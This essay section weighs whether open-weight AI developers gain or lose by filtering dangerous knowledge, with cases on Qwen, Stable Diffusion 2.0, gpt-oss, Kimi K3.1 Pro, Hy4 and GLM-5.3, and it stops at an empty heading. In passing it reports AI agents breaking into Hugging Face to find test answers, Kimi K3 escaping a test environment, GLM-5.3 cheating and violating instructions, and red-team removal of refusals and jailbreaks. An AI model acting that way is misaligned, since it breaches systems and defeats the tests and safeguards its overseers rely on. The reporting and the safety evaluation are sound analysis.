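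It is hard to tell how many customers object on principle, although such objections are easy to find. Casper found about 7,000 altered models, roughly one in 300 of the more than two million public models that Hugging Face (2026) had in 2025. The proportion of users could be much higher, since thousands of people can use one popular upload. But developers who choose models for a living tend to give other reasons for their choices. Mozilla found that cost and privacy came first, and a protected model can satisfy both. McKinsey's *Open source in the age of AI* reports that organizations like open technology because it could save them money, helps them understand the model better, and interests their developers. However, these surveys may not have listed "freedom from restrictions" as a possible answer.

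### Qwen with its politics removed

Qwen is a heavily restricted model that people chose anyway. Alibaba's models avoid or slant answers on subjects that are sensitive in China, and two companies now publish versions edited to remove this behavior. Interpretic AI put 113 politically sensitive questions in Chinese to Qwen3.8-27B and judged 98 of the answers censored, compared with four from its edited version. Hirundo, which evaluates and repairs models for businesses, edited Qwen3-Coder, a programming model. On 500 questions that Hirundo wrote, the share of answers with censorship, bias or propaganda fell from 46.6% to 4.0%.

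Both companies have an interest in finding that Qwen needs fixing. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) found no outside replication of either study by November 1. It also reports that Interpretic did not name the language model that graded the answers or publish a paper or code for the edit. However, academic researchers have reported in *PNAS Nexus* that Chinese models refuse more political questions than other models do, so the direction of the result is credible even if the exact figures are not.

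This restriction did not visibly hurt Qwen3.8-27B's popularity. Alibaba released the model in August 2026, and within a month it had more than 13,000 likes on Hugging Face, the fastest start of any model there, according to 凤凰网. Most of those users presumably wanted a capable model that runs on a modest machine and did not plan to ask it about Chinese politics in Chinese. A gap in its knowledge of virology might well bother them just as little. But a like takes little effort, and nobody can say how popular an uncensored version would have been.

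The parallel is also limited because Qwen's political restrictions mostly suppress things the model knows, so a third party can remove them and leave everything else in place. Users who object to the restrictions can stay with Qwen and use the edited version. No similarly quick edit can restore virology to a filtered model. A specialist company could in principle train the subject back in and sell the result to laboratories, but if it published the weights, as Interpretic and Hirundo did with theirs, everyone else would get the same knowledge.

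### The break-in at Hugging Face

Some customers need what a safeguard blocks, as Hugging Face did after AI agents broke into part of its systems in July 2026. The agents were OpenAI models looking for the answers to tests that OpenAI's staff had set them, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reported, but Hugging Face did not know that at first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face wanted AI to reconstruct the intruders' actions from a log of more than 17,000 events.

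Hugging Face's security team first sent the attack log to leading models through commercial services. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies these models as Claude Opus and Fable. The log contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the services' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then downloaded GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The work took hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen credentials in the log stayed on those machines.

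The company behaved as premise 2 describes. A safeguard got in its way, so it went to a free model that did the job. It did not object to safeguards in general, and wrote that the episode was not an argument against them on hosted models. It also used GLM 5.2 for only one job, so the other developers lost less than if it had left for good. Half the developers in SlashData's survey use open and closed models side by side, so many customers could keep a protected model for ordinary work and add another for the subject the protected model lacks.

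The safeguards in this case ran on a company's servers, so the company could switch them off for a customer it trusted. If Z.ai had removed hacking knowledge from GLM 5.2 itself, nobody could have granted Hugging Face an exception. Removing knowledge therefore gives customers in the protected field a stronger reason to leave than filtering a hosted model does. A security team in the middle of a break-in is unlikely to wait for a retrained version.

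Hugging Face recommends that defenders choose and test a capable model they can run themselves before an incident happens. A business that follows this advice will care about hacking knowledge in an open model even in years when the business isn't attacked. The affected group is therefore larger than the set of companies under attack.

### One hundred customers

It matters how the loss of value from protection is spread among customers. Suppose a developer's model has 100 customers, and each would get 100 points of value from it without protection. The developer can use either knowledge removal, which lowers the value by 50 points for each of five customers and doesn't affect the other 95, or fine-tuning resistance, which lowers it by two points for each of the 100.

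Knowledge removal does more damage in total than fine-tuning resistance, 250 points against 200, but it would drive away fewer customers. Suppose a rival offers an equally good unprotected model for free, and switching takes no effort. With knowledge removal, the five customers who lost 50 points each leave, while the other 95 have nothing to gain by switching. With fine-tuning resistance, every customer can gain two points by switching, so the developer loses the whole market.

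A customer leaves whenever

$$d > a + s,$$

where $d$ is what protection costs that customer, $a$ is how much better the protected model would otherwise be than the rival, and $s$ is the cost of switching. If the rival is the better model, $a$ is negative. The table applies this rule to several rivals.

| The unprotected rival | Leave after knowledge removal | Leave after fine-tuning resistance |
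|---|---|---|
| Equally good, and switching costs nothing | 5 | 100 |
| Equally good, but switching costs 5 points | 5 | 0 |
| 3 points worse, and switching costs nothing | 5 | 0 |
| 60 points worse, and switching costs nothing | 0 | 0 |
| 3 points better, and switching costs nothing | 100 | 100 |
| Equally good, but its license costs 40 customers 10 points each | 5 | 60 |
| Equally good, but 20 customers, one of them among the five, refuse its country of origin | 4 | 80 |

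Fine-tuning resistance is the riskier choice against an equal rival, but a small lead or a small obstacle to switching removes the risk entirely. The five specialists leave in nearly every case, because few practical obstacles would outweigh a 50-point difference for them. If the rival is better by three points, everyone leaves whether or not the developer protects its model.

A two-point loss is an optimistic estimate for current fine-tuning resistance. Exam scores don't directly measure a model's value to customers, but a loss as large as TAR's would be hard to offset with a slight advantage in quality.

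Switching models takes work. In Mozilla's survey, 23% of users of open models complained about complex deployment, hosting or scaling, 24% about maintenance and updates, and 18% about evaluating or comparing models. A team that changes models has to redo some of this work, along with any fine-tuning. A new customer has nothing to redo, which fits Lambert and Brand's figures, where old models stay in use while new projects use others.

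The example also assumes that the five customers already know they need the missing subject. Suppose instead that each of the 100 has a 5% chance of needing it at some point, and would switch models then. If switching would mean losing five points, the expected loss today is only a quarter of a point, which is enough to decide between two otherwise equal models but hardly anything else. If the need is urgent and switching in a hurry would mean losing the full 50 points, the expected loss rises to 2.5 points, and knowledge removal puts off a new customer slightly more than fine-tuning resistance does. That could happen with hacking, where the need tends to arise suddenly. It is much less likely with virology, because a bank would not suddenly need to study a pathogen.

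### A worse, restricted or Chinese rival

Some leading open models have equally capable rivals. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 each solved 69% of the tasks on DeepSWE when testers ran them in the same agent software, according to 凤凰网's account of Hugging Face's report. Kimi K3.1 Pro later led GLM-5.3 by about eight points in Amazon's comparison. A developer with such a lead could accept a small loss in performance from protection until a competitor caught up, which may take only a few months in this market.

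An average over software tasks can mislead a specialist, who needs a model that is good in one field. Open models are weak at scientific work. On Terminal-Bench-Science, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13% and most of the other open models scored under 10%, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a closed model, scored 63%. A biologist who wants the best help available is probably using a closed model already, so a developer that filters biology out of an open model may have few such customers to lose. It may soon have more, since Hugging Face users published 14,800 scientific models between January and late November 2026, compared with about 6,200 in the same period of 2025.

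Free weights still cost money to run. Infrastructure was the most common complaint in Mozilla's survey, at 27%, while only 17% said the models did not perform well enough. A protected model that needs half the hardware of its unprotected rivals could keep customers who would leave if they compared only quality. Lower running costs also discourage customers from leaving open models altogether. On DeepSWE, the average task cost $3.99 with GLM-5.3 and $13.41 with Claude Fable 5, for nearly the same success rate.

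Licenses matter less than they used to. Meta offers Muse-Glimmer-30B under the Apache license, which allows almost any use, and the model has 1.25 million downloads. As long as several good models come with such terms, a protected model gains little from a permissive license. It would gain more if its main rivals' licenses barred large companies or required a fee.

Many Western buyers worry, at least officially, about a model's country of origin. Committees of the US House of Representatives are investigating Airbnb, Cursor and DoorDash over their use of Chinese models, Luria reports. The concern has some technical basis. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 27.2% of the time when a request mentioned Tibet and 19% when it did not. Hirundo, which sells a remedy for such problems, found that 70% of the apps Qwen3-Coder wrote for an American defense contractor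 were open to a known attack, compared with 59% for a Chinese one. Hirundo tested only one model on one task, which it picked because an earlier small sample showed the clearest gap there, and it cannot tell whether the gap was deliberate.

Companies keep using Chinese models despite their worries, and their behavior is the better guide. About 70% of new fine-tunes in February 2026 started from a Chinese model. According to 华尔街见闻, most of the American open releases with more than 100 billion parameters in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese models. Hugging Face, an American company, chose the Chinese model GLM 5.2 when handling its own stolen credentials. Some buyers surely refuse to use Chinese models, especially in government and defense, but they appear to be a minority.

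Some evidence suggests that American models attract extra demand. Lambert and Brand compare each model's downloads with those of the tenth most popular model of similar size at the same age. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b still had 20 times as many downloads as this benchmark after six months, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had 11 times as many after two months. Lambert and Brand take this as evidence that American models have lasting appeal. But few strong models of that size were available for comparison, and the Chinese GLM-5 also reached 20 times the benchmark for larger models after a month.

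A preference for American or European models shields a developer only from Chinese competition. In the autumn of 2026, Mistral, Meta, Nvidia, Reflection and Thinking Machines all released open models that drew attention on Hugging Face. An American developer that protects its model must therefore compete even for customers who avoid Chinese models, and some of the rival models will be unprotected.

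### Stable Diffusion 2.0

Stability AI tried something like this experiment in November 2022 with version 2.0 of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download and run. The company removed knowledge from the model by taking nude and pornographic pictures out of its training data. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reports that founder Emad Mostaque said an open model could not safely contain both children and nudity, because a user could combine them. The earlier versions remained free to download, so every user had a less filtered alternative from the same company.

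Many users were angry about Stable Diffusion 2. Creative Bloq collected comments from one who complained on Reddit that the developers had "nerfed the model" and another who thought the choice should be the end user's. A third said the filter reacted to every other classical painting. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted* judged the new version technically superior but predicted that apps would not rush to adopt it.

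Besides the filter, version 2.0 had a new text encoder, the part of the system that interprets the prompt, trained on different data. Users found that asking for a picture in the style of a particular artist no longer worked well, and many assumed that Stability AI had removed the artists. Mostaque denied any specific filtering of artists, according to *Ai image generator stable diffusion version 2 nsfw artists data changes* (2022). Some of the backlash therefore had nothing to do with protection. Customers of a protected language model could make the same mistake. They cannot easily test what a filter did, so they may blame it for any weakness they notice, and some of the 95 in the example above would leave even though the filter had taken nothing from them.

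The filter did affect many users who weren't looking for nudes, because it made version 2.0 poor at drawing people. It relied on "punsafe", a classifier's estimate of the probability that a picture was unsafe. Stability AI had set the limit at 0.1, which excluded many ordinary photographs of people. About two weeks later, the company released version 2.1. According to the model's description, *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, Stability AI trained version 2.0 for another 55,000 steps with the limit at 0.1, then for 155,000 steps with the limit at 0.98. At 0.98, the filter discards a picture only if the classifier is almost certain it is unsafe. Weights & Biases' *Stable Diffusion 2.1* credits the change with better pictures of people.

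Hobbyists usually say they mostly stayed with version 1.5, which fits the prediction that apps would not move. Nobody seems to have published usage figures comparing 1.5 with the two later versions, so the number of users version 2.1 won back is unknown. It is also impossible to separate those who stayed for the nudity from those who stayed because their favorite prompts and add-ons worked only with the older model.

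Stability AI had imposed both kinds of loss from the hundred-customer example at once. A large group lost something it badly wanted, and nearly everyone who generated images of people lost a little. Version 2.1 reduced the small, general loss, but it could not do much for the large group without defeating the filter's purpose.

### From pictures to biology and hacking

A biology filter on a language model differs from Stability AI's filter mainly in how many customers want the filtered material. Many people who made pictures at home wanted nudity, but very few customers of a language model want to know how to make a virus spread faster. The biology filter that O'Brien and colleagues built also caused no measurable harm outside biology, unlike Stability AI's filter, which caused a general loss that version 2.1 had to repair. The Stable Diffusion case therefore gives little reason to expect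 large numbers of customers to leave a language model that lacks dangerous virology knowledge.

An older model is also a weaker rival among language models. Version 1.5 was only a month or so old and still good at what its users wanted, but language models improve so quickly that someone who stays with last year's version to avoid a restriction gives up a lot of ability in every other subject. That holds only until another company releases an unprotected model as capable as the new one.

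Businesses may also react differently from hobbyists. A company that offers a public image generator may be relieved that it cannot produce pornography, and Creative Bloq thought the filter sensible for reputational reasons. A company that builds a customer service assistant has the same reason to prefer a model that cannot explain how to make a weapon, but it can get most of that benefit from an ordinary filter on its own server.

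A filter on hacking knowledge would resemble Stability AI's much more closely. Security work is in wide demand, and there is no sharp line between it and ordinary programming, just as there is none between indecent photographs and ordinary photographs of people. A strict filter may make the model worse at finding bugs or writing secure code, which would give programmers with no interest in attacking anything a reason to leave, while a looser filter would leave in more of what an attacker wants. Programmers are among the largest groups of customers for open models, and they have several unprotected ones to choose from.

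## Developers that have shipped protected models, and their reasons

Between August 2025 and November 2026, OpenAI, Moonshot and Tencent each released an open-weight model after removing dangerous material from its training data. All three models had free unprotected rivals. Premise 3 is that a developer's gains from protection don't outweigh its losses, so these releases contradict the premise only if the developers had something to lose from protection.

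### How free weights bring in money

Most open-weight developers also charge for access to their models on their own servers. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro, half the rates for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. A version that Moonshot describes as two to three times as fast costs twice as much. Other companies can host the same weights and undercut the developer, but most customers cannot host a model this large themselves, so many will pay somebody to run it. The files for the earlier Kimi K3 take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026).

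A license can also bring a developer publicity. Moonshot's 2025 license for Kimi K2, which Willison quotes, lets anyone use the model commercially, but a product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the name "Kimi K2".

Other developers earn their money less directly from their open models. Alibaba hopes to sell cloud computing to people who build on Qwen. Nvidia gives models away and sells the processors that run them. Huawei benefits in the same way from other companies' models. According to TechNode, it announced that its Atlas A3 and Ascend 950 systems can run Kimi K3.1 Pro. Thinking Machines sells a service for fine-tuning open models. OpenAI makes nearly all its money from closed models.

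Protection affects these businesses very differently. The table gives the likely effects, judging by what each kind of protection takes away from customers.

| Source of income | Likely effect of knowledge removal | Likely effect of fine-tuning resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Loses customers who need the missing subject, unless the developer also hosts a complete version | Loses customers of every kind if general quality drops |
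| Cloud computing | Little | Fewer customers rent machines to fine-tune the model |
| Fine-tuning services | Loses jobs in the missing subject | Makes the product much harder to sell |
| Processors | Very little | Some lost demand from people who fine-tune |
| Reputation | May please governments and cautious buyers, and annoy hobbyists | Lower test scores are bad publicity |

A developer could even profit from knowledge removal by publishing a filtered model and charging vetted security companies for the unfiltered version. None of the three companies seems to have tried this, although Moonshot has built both versions. All three used knowledge removal, not fine-tuning resistance, as one would expect from the table.

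### OpenAI's gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 in two sizes, with about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters, under the permissive Apache 2.0 license. According to its model card, the technical description released with the weights, OpenAI filtered harmful content out of the data for the first stage of training, especially hazardous knowledge about biology. OpenAI reused filters from GPT-4o, so the protection probably cost very little.

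OpenAI then attacked its own model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, call their method malicious fine-tuning. They set out to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could before anyone outside had the weights:

1. They removed the refusals with further reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests.
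2. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web.
3. For hacking, they trained it as a coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.
4. They compared the results with closed models and with other open-weight models on tests of dangerous ability.

The retrained gpt-oss still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level of ability at which its safety policy calls for stronger safeguards. The retrained model may have been slightly ahead of other open-weight models in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. According to the model card, at least one existing open model came close to it on most of the biology tests without special training. Wallace and colleagues write that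 these findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

This test was more demanding than most attackers could manage, because OpenAI has more computing power and better training methods than nearly all of them. Three independent groups of experts reviewed the plan, and OpenAI adopted many of their recommendations. But the study measured how dangerous the whole model could become, and had no unfiltered gpt-oss for comparison. A model could score below o3 because it lacks biology knowledge or because it is smaller. A filtered model can also find much of the removed material by browsing the web. Casper and colleagues count the gpt-oss filter as a failed attempt.

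The filter does not seem to have deterred users, since Lambert and Brand found the larger model still far ahead of others its size in adoption after six months. The model was weaker on general knowledge. According to its model card, it answered about 17% of questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, compared with 23% for OpenAI's small closed model o4-mini. OpenAI attributes this to the model's size. A filter aimed at biological weapons is unlikely to cause gaps in general knowledge, though users who encounter such gaps cannot easily tell whether the filter is responsible.

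gpt-oss is weaker evidence against premise 3 than its popularity suggests. OpenAI can be careful with an open model because it does not depend on gpt-oss for income, and customers who give up on gpt-oss may well switch to OpenAI's closed models. Because OpenAI has a large closed business, a scandal over a biological attack would also hurt it far more than losing a few downloads.

### Moonshot's filter for hacking

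Moonshot has more at stake, since Kimi is its main product and customers can get the weights for free. It also chose to filter out hacking, for which there is large legitimate demand.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task at once. The original K3 was not especially good at hacking. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it in July. In one of their tests, described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a model is given a vulnerability and must produce a complete working attack. K3 scored 32.2% overall, while leading US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

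*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot found the model's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities rose steadily during the extra training. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material scattered through its mid-training data (the text it uses between the first broad stage of training and the last) and to security tasks among the reinforcement learning exercises. For the open release, Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

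Moonshot then measured the difference on an in-house test built from recently disclosed vulnerabilities in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing, with the program's usual defenses switched on. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds that the old K3 scored 33.3% on the same test and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, an open-weight rival, scored 85.7%.

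Without the filter, the new training would have raised the score by about 57 points. The filter cut that gain by 9.5 points, or one sixth. Maier calls the effect more modest than the framing suggests, which is fair because the model still succeeds at four out of five attacks.

Even that effect is uncertain. The four scores match 7, 17, 18 and 19 tasks solved out of 21. The test may have had a larger multiple of 21 tasks, but if it had 21, the model solved two fewer with the filter, and DeepSeek led by one. Two equally good models could easily differ by that much through luck. The jump from K3 to K3.1 Pro is far too large to be luck, so the test is good evidence that the model learned to hack but poor evidence that the filter did much to stop it.

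### Whether coding suffered

Moonshot announced the filter alongside strong coding results. It reported scores of 65.7% for K3.1 Pro, 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests models on realistic command-line tasks. Franzen reports that Artificial Analysis ran the same test independently and measured 67% for K3.1 Pro, up from 13% for K3. Moonshot also reported that K3.1 Pro beat both closed models on SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming jobs.

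These results rule out serious damage to coding but not a small loss, because they compare the filtered K3.1 Pro only with K3 or a competitor. Moonshot ran the exploit test on both the filtered and unfiltered versions, but the published comparison doesn't include their coding scores. If the unfiltered version would have scored 69% on Terminal-Bench, the filter made the model a few points worse for ordinary programmers, and nobody outside the company could know.

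The same gap affects security customers. The Artificial Analysis (2026) Cyber Index combines three tests of how well agents find and fix vulnerabilities, which is defensive work. K3.1 Pro scored 64% on it at launch, compared with 41% for K3 and 57% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. On a version of CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities, K3.1 Pro scored 95%, up from 58% for K3. A company that wants to check its own software would probably be happy with the filtered model.

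The order was reversed on an outside test of how well models attack systems. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* tests models on 100 practice websites and services without giving them any source code. To solve one, a model must complete and prove four stages of an attack.

| Model | Moonshot's exploit test | Artificial Analysis Cyber Index (defense) | BB Arena, solved out of 100 |
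|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 41% | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the filter | 90.5% | – | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 64% | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% | 57% | 21 |
| Tencent Hy4 Flash | – | – | 9 |
| GLM-5.3 | – | – | 8 |

K3.1 Pro beats DeepSeek's model at defense and loses to it at attack, on tests by different organizations. Moonshot would hope for this result if its filter had separated defensive from offensive ability. But the models differ in many other ways, and only the first column compares two versions of the same model. GLM-5.3's developer trained it for security work, yet it solved only eight of BB Arena's practice sites, fewer than the filtered Kimi. The test seems to depend on skills that have little to do with how much security data a model has seen.

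In BB Arena's runs, DeepSeek's model solved more sites than Moonshot's K3.1 Pro and cost $1.59 per solved site, compared with $14.84. Professionals who test customers' websites by attacking them therefore have reason to prefer DeepSeek's model regardless of Moonshot's filter. Moonshot had probably already lost most of these testers as customers, so it had fewer left to lose by filtering.

### Retraining and use

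The weights of K3.1 Pro have been available for about a month to anyone who wants to retrain it. None of these tests tried to train the missing skill back in, so we don't know how much work it would take to get around the protection.

Restoring K3.1 Pro's hacking ability may take less work than restoring the missing knowledge in the biology models in *Deep Ignorance*, which were never trained on the filtered material. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro from K3 and removed security data only from the later stages of training, so the weights still held whatever K3 had learned before that. An attacker would be adding to partial knowledge, and practice exercises for hackers are easy to find. But reinforcement learning on a model with 2.8 trillion parameters needs a lot of expensive hardware that most criminals don't have, and criminals who want a better open hacking model can use DeepSeek's.

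A month is too short to tell whether Moonshot is losing customers because of the filter. Any change in use would also be hard to attribute to the filter, because the company released a much better model and priced it a third below K3. For nearly two weeks before the weights appeared, the model was available only through Moonshot's hosted service, which may have brought in some extra business.

### Tencent's Hy4

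Tencent followed on November 4, when it launched Hy4. Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026) reports that the company limited the model's cybersecurity training data to "defensive" content and filtered out material on exploit development, reverse engineering and penetration testing.

As described, Tencent's filter goes further than Moonshot's and removes more of what legitimate customers use. Companies pay penetration testers to attack their systems. Defenders study viruses by reverse engineering them, which means working out what a program does from its compiled form. A security company that reads about the filter has good reason to try another model first.

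Whether the filter worked is harder to judge than for Kimi, because there is no published score for an unfiltered Hy4. BB Arena tested the smaller Hy4 Flash, which solved nine of the 100 practice sites at $1.24 per solved site, the lowest cost of any model on the list. If Tencent trained Hy4 Flash on the same filtered data, the model may have learned to do this from ordinary web programming or from the defensive material, since an explanation of how to fix a vulnerability usually describes the vulnerability too.

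Tencent released the full model's weights on November 20 under the Apache 2.0 license, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026). The release included a safety evaluation card. It also included resources for fine-tuning, so Tencent was willing to help people retrain the model and evidently saw no conflict between that and the filter. Ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to restore much hacking skill, but someone with a collection of exploits can use the same resources.

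Early use of Hy4 Flash looks healthy. By Tencent's own count, reported in a TechNode headline from November 19, the model handled more than 50 trillion tokens on its first day. That traffic could have come from WeChat and Tencent's many other products, so the figure is more relevant to premise 3 than to customer preference. A developer that is its own largest customer risks little by filtering its model, because its own products won't leave for a rival.

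Alibaba, whose open models are the most widely adapted, can limit what attackers download more simply, by withholding a model's weights. BB Arena lists its Qwen4 Max as proprietary, so outsiders can use the model but can't retrain the weights themselves. Withholding a model is more secure than any filter and keeps all the hosting income with Alibaba. A company worried about misuse of its best model may prefer this to protecting an open release, especially if its smaller open models already bring in enough cloud customers.

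### Z.ai sold the skill instead

Z.ai made the opposite choice with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practice security tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Z.ai reported a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which requires models to develop attacks on real vulnerabilities, it trailed only those two among the models Z.ai tested.

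Z.ai treated this as a selling point. It announced that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them of high or critical severity, including some in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software. It offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. It had also just gained some useful publicity from Hugging Face's use of GLM 5.2 after the July break-in.

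Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 first and held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying weights. According to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), which quotes the researcher, Z.ai screens risky requests, monitors the model's work and has trained it to reject malicious tasks. Only the effects of that training are included in the weights, so GLM-5.3 counts as an unprotected model. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the model once the weights were public.

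Outside tests found that GLM-5.3 was capable and its safeguards were weak. CAISI assessed the model in September and found it the most capable open-weight model for cyber work, and Barry's later ranking matched this finding. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found that the model succeeded at multistage attacks and, in separate tests, violated instructions. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, without retraining it, and that the same techniques failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it competes with Z.ai and sells only closed models,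 but CAISI had no such interest in finding the model capable.

GLM-5.3 is the best indication of what a developer gives up by filtering out hacking data. Z.ai used the model's hacking skill to attract security companies, open-source maintainers and press coverage. Moonshot could have similarly advertised its unfiltered model as the best open model for security research, since it would have beaten DeepSeek's on Moonshot's own test, 90.5% to 85.7%. Instead, Moonshot released a filtered model that came second to DeepSeek's, and published the figures showing this.

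### What the companies say, and what else might move them

Moonshot's stated aim is modest. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company does not want its open weights to push "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" any further. Maier adds that Moonshot ranks K3.1 Pro behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Moonshot also argued that open models help defenders, for example by checking old software that nobody else reviews, and that capability should spread gradually. A filter that removed nearly all hacking skill would defeat the purpose of helping defenders, so the mild filter is at least consistent with Moonshot's stated aims.

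The principle permits an open model to be as dangerous as closed models were a few months earlier. Closed models improve quickly, so Moonshot could eventually release a model that solves every task on its current test without breaking its commitment.

Tencent told Reuters that it recognizes the risks of advanced cyber and biological capabilities and is committed to a more responsible approach to training and release. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed gpt-oss in July 2025, he said he wanted more time for safety tests because nobody can take weights back after release. All three companies give safety as their reason. They may be telling the truth, but a safety motive is hard to tell apart from several others when acting on it requires little sacrifice.

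Government pressure is the most plausible of these reasons for the Chinese companies. Constantin reports that the White House accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips. K3 attracted more attention in August by escaping from a test environment to look up answers online. Axios reported that the Trump administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate open models. China also published draft export controls on some AI hacking tools about a week before Moonshot's announcement. The draft came late to have caused the filter, since Moonshot had to decide what to remove before it trained the released model. But a large Chinese company may hear of a rule well before the public does, and Tencent launched Hy4 a few weeks after the draft. None of the companies cited government pressure as a reason, so this is a guess based on the timing.

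That explanation fits OpenAI poorly, because the American government was encouraging open-weight releases in the summer of 2025 and OpenAI had already been filtering GPT-4o's data for its own purposes.

Reputation may matter more to these developers than they would admit. Moonshot's announcement made headlines around the world about a Chinese company that had curbed its model's hacking ability. That is a lot of good publicity for a difference of perhaps two tasks on an in-house test. It may also reassure Western companies that want to use Kimi but have to explain the choice to their lawyers. But developers could get less credit for filtering as it becomes common, and Tencent's filter was already the second in two weeks.

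It is harder to find evidence that fear of lawsuits motivated developers, and none of the statements quoted here mentions it. The Apache license that OpenAI and Tencent used disclaims liability toward people who use the model, but a victim of an attack never agreed to the license. A company that had taken reasonable precautions would presumably be better placed in court, which would give a developer a reason to filter, and to say so publicly, even if the filter did little.

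The other motives lead a developer to protect a model only if doing so is cheap. OpenAI already had its filters. Tencent could build its filter into a training run it was already planning. Moonshot filtered only the later stages of K3's training, so it did not have to retrain the model from the beginning. It did need two versions for its comparison, and the computing bill could have been large if it discovered the problem in a nearly finished model and had to repeat part of the training. But it could just as easily have compared two short runs, and it hasn't published the cost.

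### How much these releases prove

OpenAI filtered its model in 2025 with no agreement among open-weight developers to do the same, and Moonshot filtered out hacking data while Z.ai was promoting GLM-5.3 for its hacking ability. These cases contradict the literal claim that free rivals will keep developers from protecting their models unless they coordinate or a law requires it.

It is less clear that premise 3 is false. Suppose $G$ is everything a developer gains from protecting a model, including a clear conscience, and $C$ is everything it loses. A developer that acts in its own interest protects the model when

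$$G > C.$$

If a company protected its model, $G$ was larger than $C$ for that company. But $G$ could have been close to zero if $C$ was too, so the choice doesn't show whether the company would have accepted losing 5% of its customers.

$C$ was tiny for gpt-oss because OpenAI already had the filter, few users needed the biology it removed, and OpenAI didn't rely on the model for revenue. The release is further evidence that premise 1 fails for biology, but it barely tests premise 3.

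Moonshot and Tencent both removed something that some customers want. Moonshot gave up a claim to having the best open hacking model, and Tencent openly excluded material that penetration testers use. Those are real losses, so premise 3 is probably false in its strongest form, in which a developer gains nothing worth having. But both losses look small. K3.1 Pro kept five sixths of its new hacking skill and did very well on outside tests of defense. Hy4 may have lost more, but its smaller version still performed about as well as unfiltered models, and Tencent can use Hy4 in its own products.

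Neither company has yet had to decide whether to filter a model when doing so would put it at a serious competitive disadvantage. A better test would come if Moonshot found that filtering its next model lowered its ordinary coding score by five points while DeepSeek and Z.ai were level with it. If Moonshot filtered the model anyway, and did the same with the following one, that would be strong evidence against premise 3. So far each company has filtered one open-weight generation for the danger in question, and the two Chinese filters are only weeks old.

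The evidence therefore supports a narrower premise, that developers will make small sacrifices to protect their models. Nobody has shown that they will make large ones. That would explain why the companies chose filters over fine-tuning resistance, and perhaps also why Moonshot's filter left so much hacking ability in place. A stricter filter would have protected more, but it would have started to remove abilities that programmers pay for.

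## What one protected release achieves while unprotected models remain

OpenAI, Moonshot and Tencent each lost little by protecting a model. Premise 4 is that protection also achieves little, because attackers switch to an unprotected model. This is true whenever an equally dangerous unprotected model is available, as one now is in biology. In hacking, a protected model that is well ahead of its rivals can keep some capabilities from attackers, though probably only for some weeks. Attackers also don't always choose which model they use, although the premise assumes they do.

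### The attacker's best option

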